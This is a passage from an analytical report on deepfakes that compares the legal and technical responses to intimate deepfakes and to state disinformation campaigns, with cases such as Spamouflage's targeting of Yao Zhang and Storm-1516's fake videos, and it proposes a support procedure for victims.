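For images of adults, the Take It Down Act avoids this difficulty by requiring a reasonable expectation of privacy only when the image is real. For deepfakes, it relies on lack of consent. Consent is a sounder basis for the law because it covers both stolen images and those made with a nudification tool. A defendant could still argue that a fake is a form of fiction, and the state rulings don't settle that. But the Act's other conditions, such as harm or an intent to cause it, leave little legitimate speech at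 risk.

#### Election deepfakes

California tried a similar approach to election content with two laws in September 2024. AB 2839 banned knowingly or recklessly distributing materially deceptive election content, such as a deepfake likely to damage a candidate, starting 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report and to label some of the rest.

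Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advert in which an AI-generated Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire", challenged two California laws on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a disclaimer in lettering as large as the largest text in the video, which would have filled the screen in Kohls's advert. Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down both laws, AB 2839 because it violated the First Amendment and AB 2655 because it conflicted with platforms' immunity under Section 230.

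Political speech receives the strongest constitutional protection, and Mendez thought California had less restrictive options. Candidates and officials could answer a false video, and the state could rely on existing laws against defamation, fraud and the misuse of someone's likeness. AB 2839 could also punish people for a video that had harmed nobody.

The reasoning is persuasive for a parody three months before a vote, but weaker for a realistic fake that appears on the eve of the poll, when there is no time to answer it. A narrower law might survive a court challenge. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it didn't doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A deepfake of a county clerk announcing the wrong election day would fall under this, and a judge could confirm that the date was wrong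 without deciding any political question.

A content ban raises a constitutional problem even when the author is foreign. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The right at stake belonged to the American who wanted to read it. A ban can still punish the foreign author in theory, but it seldom does.

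California's laws therefore put the most pressure on people like Kohls, who publish under their own names and within reach of the courts. Such people are often the intended targets of laws against intimate deepfakes. The courts haven't resolved the separate challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, which concerns tools rather than pictures.

#### One right for every likeness

The proposed NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. People could sue those who made or shared replicas of them without permission, and platforms would have to remove the replicas once notified. Heirs could inherit the right. Actors and record companies are among the Act's main supporters, and its design suits a singer whose voice has been cloned to sell someone else's song.

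On paper, the bill would apply the same rule to a nude fake of a schoolgirl and a fake speech by a senator. But its sponsors had to make room for political speech, so it exempts replicas in news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless they show sexually explicit conduct. The single right is therefore strict for sexual images and looser for everything else, much the same division the courts have drawn.

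A likeness right would also miss much state propaganda. An X account used a man's identity against Talarico, and that man could have used such a right to demand the removal of a video that copied his face. But the right would not have covered the staged ballots in Bucks County, an invented newsreader, or a genuine clip of Julia Roberts with a false caption.

### How the word "deepfake" shapes the defences

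Daepp and colleagues argue that the term leads defenders to choose the wrong tools. They interviewed 72 people in 55 sessions, 35 in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India just after its general election that year. In Taiwan they spoke to people who counter manipulation, such as fact-checkers, officials and journalists. In India they also interviewed people who make political content, including consultants and influencers.

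Defenders in both places had expected AI to produce mainly deceptive attacks on candidates, so they taught the public to spot AI images, formed deepfake analysis units, and built or bought detectors. The researchers credit this work with helping to limit hostile deepfakes. But most of the AI portrayals of politicians that people encountered were not deceptive attacks. The researchers sorted these portrayals by tone and by whether the use of AI was obvious.

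| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a prime minister's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as rivals' faces in a comic film scene | Deepfakes in the narrow sense, such as a speech altered to include a controversial remark |

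A detector would flag all four types, although only the last is meant to deceive voters about something a rival did. Flagging the obvious fakes would also do little, because their appeal doesn't depend on viewers believing they are real. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, said of one image, "We purposefully made it more cartoony." Viewers who liked its message didn't care whether it was real.

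The Taiwanese defenders worried more about volume. Operators used AI to reword the same message many times, a technique the researchers call "AIPasta", so that a coordinated campaign looked like the work of many separate people. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which so many requests hit a website that real visitors can't get in. Checking whether one video is authentic doesn't stop this. The researchers recommend looking for unusual amounts of AI content across whole sets of comments, monitoring several platforms and languages together, and giving accounts visible reputations.

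The study also suggests why sexual deepfakes spread widely while hostile political ones stayed fairly rare. Indian creators feared arrest, and influencers feared losing clients if they were exposed. Makers of sexual deepfakes worked where the law was unclear or unenforced and had no public reputation to protect. If this is right, enforcing the law should deter many people who make intimate deepfakes, as it already deters local campaigners. The study didn't find the same fears restraining foreign states.

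The interviews can't prove that the word caused the mistaken priorities, because they had no comparison group of defenders who used another term, and alarming news stories could have had the same effect. Hostile deepfakes may also have been rare partly because the preparations worked. The interviews included no content creators in Taiwan, so the evidence about motives comes from India. Hidden, hostile fakes look less exceptional after the Talarico video than they did in 2024. The argument about priorities still holds for an agency with a fixed budget, because money spent on authenticating single videos can't also pay for tracing networks of accounts.

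A similar confusion can affect victims, although the study didn't examine this. A government may count funding a deepfake detector as help for women targeted by sexual deepfakes, when most of them need the fakes removed faster or a police officer who takes their report.

The table sets each tool against the two problems.

| Tool | For a person in an intimate deepfake | For a public facing a state campaign |
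| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark or metadata on AI output | May prove the image false or lead police to an account; nudification apps can leave it out | Identifies fakes from mainstream tools; a state can use an unmarked one |
| Signed metadata on genuine recordings | Little use, unless it authenticates the original photo | Helps newsrooms confirm real footage and rebut false denials |
| Visible AI label | Leaves the sexual image in view | Makes headlines less credible, true or false; doesn't weaken arguments |
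| Detector | Possible evidence for relatives, employers or a court; a miss could hurt her | Good for checking a few suspicious clips, poor for scanning a whole feed |
| Filter inside an AI tool | Can block nudity whatever the user's motive, if the company controls the tool | Struggles to separate propaganda from satire |
| Ban on the content | Consent gives a clear test, and state courts have upheld bans covering real images | Broad bans threaten political speech; narrow ones on voting procedures may survive but seldom reach foreign authors |
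| Right over one's likeness (proposed) | Would let her demand removal and sue | Would cover realistic copies of real people, with exceptions for news and satire |

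## Cases where one fake harms a person and serves a campaign

Some fakes both harm a person and serve a disinformation campaign. A government can spread an intimate deepfake to frighten a critic into silence, and a propagandist can use a private person's face to accuse a politician. Responders then have to help the victim and trace the operation, and work on one can interfere with the other.

### Abuse as a means of political control

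Some researchers think it is a mistake to separate sexual deepfakes from political ones. Maddocks (2020), in *'A Deepfake Porn Plot Intended to Silence Me'*, compared the two using material from Twitter and found that they silence critical speech in similar ways. She objected that people in power were rushing to combat political deepfakes while pornographic ones became normal. She proposed tackling the inequalities that lead people to aim the technology mainly at women.

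In 2018, people shared a fabricated sexual video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub tens of thousands of times on WhatsApp and Twitter. She wrote later that year that she had become much more cautious about what she posted. Few viewers believed the video, but it had a political effect because it changed what a journalist was willing to say in public.

Mahr calls this "visual coercion", in which the maker forces a sexual role on a woman to control or punish her. She places such images on a continuum of sexual violence that runs from harassment to physical assault. She also draws on feminist scholars who describe a collective harm, since each case adds to a climate of threat that other women notice. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher and herself a victim, says in The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024) that the images are a warning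 to women everywhere about what may happen if they speak up.

Deepfake abuse can have the effect of a campaign without anyone organising it. Thousands of men who have never met could each make a fake picture of a female councillor, reporter or candidate for their own reasons. If enough of those women left public life, the result would resemble something a hostile government might have paid for. The Social Science Research Council's *Image-Based Abuse* describes the abuse as "a broad effort to silence and shame people in public spaces". "Effort" suggests more coordination than most cases show, but women's absence from politics is the same whether or not the abuse was coordinated.

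Nobody seems to have measured how many women intimate deepfakes alone have driven out of politics. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the German organisation HateAid that 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered withdrawing from political work completely. The Markup cites research in which 41% of women aged 18 to 29 censored themselves to avoid online harassment. Both figures cover much more than deepfakes, and the first doesn't show how many women actually withdrew. Susanna Gibson narrowly lost a race for Virginia's legislature after a Republican operative shared real sexual recordings of her with the *Washington Post*, and young women later told her that they no longer wanted to run.

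### Why a shared cause doesn't settle the remedy

Two problems can share a cause and still need different treatment. Alcohol causes both car crashes and liver disease, and taxing it reduces both, but crash victims and liver patients still need different care. Maddocks's recommendation works like the tax. Less contempt for women would probably mean fewer intimate deepfakes and fewer smears against women candidates, but it wouldn't take down a picture that is already online or identify who controls a network of accounts.

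Two fakes can have the same result and still need different defences. Suppose one councillor resigns over a fake picture made by a neighbour, and another over fake pictures made by a foreign contractor. Removing the neighbour's picture and prosecuting the neighbour may end the first attack. The contractor will post again from a new account, so somebody also has to find the contractor's network.

Mahr argues that consent laws, advice to victims on resilience and detection tools each address only part of a systemic problem. She proposes instead to combine platform accountability, legal reform, technical safeguards and support for victims. Different people would still have to carry out each of these remedies, so she is mainly arguing for coordination.

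The continuity argument does show that, contrary to a common assumption, an influence operation need not persuade a large public. An operation meant to silence a critic can succeed by reaching a few neighbours, or only the critic. Dividing the work too neatly can also leave the victim without help. An office that handles foreign interference may regard sexual images as a matter for the local police, who may regard a foreign network as beyond their reach.

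### Counting politicians in intimate deepfakes

In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which Jankowicz founded, built a custom search engine covering 11 well-known deepfake sites and searched for every member of Congress by name, including abbreviations and nicknames. The project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* reports 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women. Nearly one in six women in Congress appeared on the sites, compared with one in 386 men. Party and state made no significant difference.

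Several pages can mention the same person in connection with one video, so the count of 26 members is more informative than the 35,239 mentions. The group also says women were 70 times more likely than men to appear. That is probably an odds ratio, since the shares differ by a factor of a little over 60. Either way, the figure depends on a single man, and finding one more would have halved it.

The researchers told the members' offices privately and withheld the names to avoid encouraging searches. Most of the images soon disappeared from the sites. The researchers couldn't explain why, but they doubted that women without a lawmaker's resources would get such a quick response.

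In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched 160 sites for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. He found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, or one in 14 women and one in 500 men. To test the method, he also searched for 100 invented names, and seven matched real adult performers, about the same rate as he found for women in parliament. The result therefore depends heavily on how well he separated politicians from performers with the same name.

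"Associated with" is also a broad term. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 sites for the 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in September 2026 and reported that 50 were affected, including one in six of the women. The table breaks down that total, and some MEPs appear in more than one row.

| What the search found | MEPs |
| --- | --- |
| Manipulated sexual images that were still online | 8 |
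| A page showing the MEP's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| A page in the MEP's name, source photos or a forum request | 11 |
| A search result whose content nobody could find any more, if it ever existed | 37 |
| A search result from a site that authorities had seized | 26 |

All eight MEPs in the first row are women, or about one in 35 women in the Parliament. That is a much smaller share than one in six, but the 22 pages linked to nudification tools are dangerous because a visitor can make a new fake in a few clicks.

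In the audit of national parliaments, exposure was no lower in countries with specific deepfake laws. Shultz had reported the opposite in an earlier blog post, based on preliminary results for about 2,200 members in eight democracies. The larger audit is better evidence, but neither result is strong evidence of whether such laws deter people, because someone in one country can make a fake of a politician in another.

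None of these counts shows why people made the images. Shultz found that women who were ministers or party leaders were more exposed than other women in parliament. That would happen if the makers wanted to punish powerful women, but also if they wanted pictures of famous ones.

### Cases with and without a proven state link

| Person | What happened | Who was behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rana Ayyub, India, 2018 | A fabricated sexual video and rape threats | No public proof |
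| Cara Hunter, Northern Ireland, 2022 | A sexual video, falsely said to show her, shortly before an election | Unknown, with no evidence of a state |
| Yao Zhang, Canada, 2024 | Intimate deepfakes and publication of her personal details | China, in the Canadian government's judgement, with high confidence |
| Carmen Lau, Britain, 2025 | Letters to neighbours with intimate deepfakes | Unproven, though she suspects China |
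| Laura Harth, Italy, 2026 | AI-generated sexual images | A Chinese police-linked network, according to her own organisation |

Ayyub had angered supporters of India's governing party, but that doesn't show anyone in the government ordered the video. Hunter, a Social Democratic and Labour Party politician, kept her seat by 14 votes. The timing suggests a political motive, and with a margin that small, even a very weak effect on voters could have ended her career.

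#### Yao Zhang and Spamouflage

Global Affairs Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’* provides the best-documented link between a state and intimate deepfakes. Transnational repression is a government's attempt to silence critics who live abroad. The campaign began on 31 August 2024 and targeted ten Mandarin-speaking people in Canada. One of them reported in September that fake X accounts had copied her name and profile picture. Two days later she said that accounts that looked automated were sharing intimate deepfakes of her. A website then published her home phone number, birth date and passport number. The Bureau's *She Exposed Beijing's Secret Police* identifies Zhang, an accountant and influencer from Quebec, as a target of this attack.

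The department based its attribution partly on reused accounts. Some of the accounts that attacked the Canadian targets had earlier taken part in Spamouflage campaigns against the Dalai Lama and candidates in the 2024 US elections. The new posts also contained stray Chinese characters and repeated the same text hundreds of times. Meta and the FBI have both linked Spamouflage to Chinese police. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) notes that the FBI attributed some of the activity to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security. This is strong evidence about the network, but no published document shows an official ordering the pictures of Zhang.

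The campaign failed as persuasion. The network produced more than 5,000 posts, and nearly all of those on X had no more than 30 views and one like, share or comment. Global Affairs Canada judged that it had minimal effect on the general public. An agency that ranked operations by reach would have put this one near the bottom, even though strangers had the home addresses of the campaign's targets and were sending them insults every day.

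#### Where the evidence is weaker

Harth is a campaigner at Safeguard Defenders, the group that exposed China's unofficial police stations abroad. The attribution of the images of her comes from Safeguard Defenders. It is plausible, because OpenAI had named the group as a target of Chinese operators a few months before. The Bureau writes that Western institutions don't dispute the attribution of the campaign against Harth, but the institutions it cites attributed the wider network and its earlier work, not these images. A New York jury convicted a man who had helped to run one of the police stations, which supports Harth's research but doesn't show who made the images.

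Lau is a former Hong Kong councillor, and the city's police have offered a reward for her. The Fuller Project's *The market for spyware is growing* describes more than a dozen letters sent to flats in her building in Maidenhead, each with a fake nude image of her and details of sexual services she was supposedly selling. Someone sent similar material about another exile, Ted Hui, to people in Australia. Human Rights Watch's *Sexual Harassment of Chinese Critics Abroad* reports that police in Britain and Australia failed to trace the material.

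Human Rights Watch contrasts this with threatening and sexually suggestive posts in 2024 about the 16-year-old daughter of Deng Yuwen, a critic of China's government. Investigators traced those posts to China's security agencies. That case makes it more likely that the Chinese state was involved in the letters, but doesn't prove it. A public bounty also encourages volunteers, so the sender could be a nationalist with no contact with officials.

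Platforms cannot take down a deepfake sent by letter, and fingerprint matching does not work on paper. The English offence of sharing an intimate deepfake covers sharing by any means, including post, but the police still need to identify a suspect.

### Private people in fakes about politicians

The October 2026 video against James Talarico, which several research groups attributed to the Russian operation Storm-1516, used the identity of a private person, a former pupil of Talarico's. When Lead Stories reached the former pupil, he called Talarico a great teacher. A second video attacked Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and showed pictures of several people who had worked for Brown, including Haya Akbik, a former intern. Akbik told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". The researcher Darren Linvill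 thought Storm-1516 had probably made this video too.

Voters were the intended target in both cases. The former pupil may still have to explain to employers and strangers that he never accused anyone of assault, and Akbik's name is attached to an invented allegation against the man she worked for.

The Canadian campaign used the same design for a different purpose. Its videos made a Chinese-speaking commentator seem to accuse then-Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and other officials of corruption and affairs. Global Affairs Canada judged that the operators wanted to discredit the commentator and provoke the authorities into investigating him, and that the politicians were secondary targets. From the videos alone, a moderator couldn't tell whether the accuser or the accused was the main target.

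Intimate-image law doesn't help these people. The Take It Down Act doesn't cover a video of a clothed man talking about a sexual assault. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) also proposes a privacy remedy only for intimate fakes. Other routes exist, but each has a serious obstacle.

| Route | What it offers | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A platform's impersonation rules | Fast suspension of the account | Other accounts keep the copies |
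| Criminal impersonation law, such as Texas's | A police investigation | The offender may be abroad |
| A lawsuit for defamation or "false light" | Damages and perhaps a court order | Needs a reachable defendant, and Texas courts don't recognise false light claims, though Ohio's do |
| European data protection law | Erasure of personal data, whether or not the fake is sexual | Works one web address at a time, often against anonymous operators |
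| A public denial | Corrects the false belief | Connects the person's name with the story again |

A denial helps these people much more than it helps the victim of an intimate deepfake, because most of the damage to them depends on viewers believing the video. The quickest ways to help are therefore to suspend the account and have a fact-checker phone the real person. The proposed NO FAKES Act would help Brown's former staff less than it would help the former pupil, because the photographs of the staff were genuine.

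### Running two responses at once

In a mixed case, the victim's helpers and the investigators should start work at the same time, and one named person should keep the victim informed about both. Canadian officials took several of the right steps when they notified the targets, complained to the Chinese embassy and contacted the platforms. The platforms removed some of the material, but new accounts kept appearing, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second ‘Spamouflage’ campaign targeting Canada-based Chinese-language commentators* (2025). During a campaign in 2023, officials also advised every member of parliament on how to protect themselves and offered those affected a briefing, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects Spamouflage campaign targeting Members of Parliament* (2023).

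A fuller procedure would run like this:

1. Ask about the victim's safety. If attackers have published her address or passport number, protecting her home and identity may be more urgent than anything online.
2. Save the evidence, and keep any copy of the image that the law allows in restricted storage.
3. Request removal immediately, without waiting to find out who is responsible.
4. Have the police ask the platform to preserve the accounts' records. In the United States, such a request obliges the company to keep them for 90 days, and the police can renew it.
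5. Give the investigators account names, timings and image fingerprints. Most of them never need to see the picture.
6. Ask the victim separately whether officials may publish her name, her photograph or a description of what happened.
7. Keep looking for copies and new accounts, and ask how much she wants to hear about them.

Lau's support shouldn't depend on proving that a state sent the letters. If a government helped only the victims of proven state attacks, she would still be waiting for help. Human Rights Watch recommends digital security and mental health support for people in her position, and both are useful whoever sent the letters.

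#### Where the two responses conflict

Investigators sometimes want a network to stay online so that they can see who joins it. The extra evidence may justify leaving an ordinary propaganda post up for another day, but leaving an intimate deepfake up prolongs the harm to the victim. The platform should therefore remove the picture as soon as someone has saved the evidence needed for the case, though it can leave the account open under observation. If investigators want the picture itself to stay up, the victim should have a veto.

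The conflict over publicity is harder to resolve, because victims want different things. Harth chose to have the fake images of herself published on her employer's website and said the shame belonged to her attackers. Lau has been taking a break from public life since December 2025. A government would take the decision away from someone like Lau if it automatically exposed every operation, but it would give someone like Harth no support if it always kept quiet.

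Leaving out a victim's name may not be enough to hide their identity. Global Affairs Canada called its targets "Individual 1" and "Individual 2" and got Individual 1's permission to use his image. But it also gave the dates and contents of Individual 2's posts on X, which would help a reader find her. She had already made the attack public herself, but when a victim hasn't, officials should leave out such details and let her read the text before they publish it.

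In an election, voters also have an interest in knowing about foreign interference. Officials can usually warn them that a foreign network is spreading fake sexual images of candidates without naming the candidates. But if only one woman is standing, the warning will identify her. She should normally decide whether officials issue it, because voters lose little by not hearing about a fake nude. An exception is reasonable if the same network is threatening other people or spreading false voting instructions. In that case, a non-partisan body, such as Canada's panel of civil servants, should decide, and tell her before any warning is issued.

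The balance is different when the fake is a false accusation. Talarico was entitled to deny the assault at once, whether or not his former pupil wanted attention. The former pupil should decide whether to give interviews or appear on camera. Officials or fact-checkers could report, without repeating his name, that the real man denies making the video, although this protects him less when the impostor has already used his name on the account.

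A government that is negotiating with another state also has a reason not to accuse it in public. Canada, for example, signed a policing agreement with China's Ministry of Public Security in January 2026, and Canada's federal police have declined to publish the text. There is no evidence that the agreement affected any victim's case. Because of this possible conflict of interest, victims should be able to tell their stories without permission, and their main helper should work for an organisation that doesn't answer to the foreign ministry.
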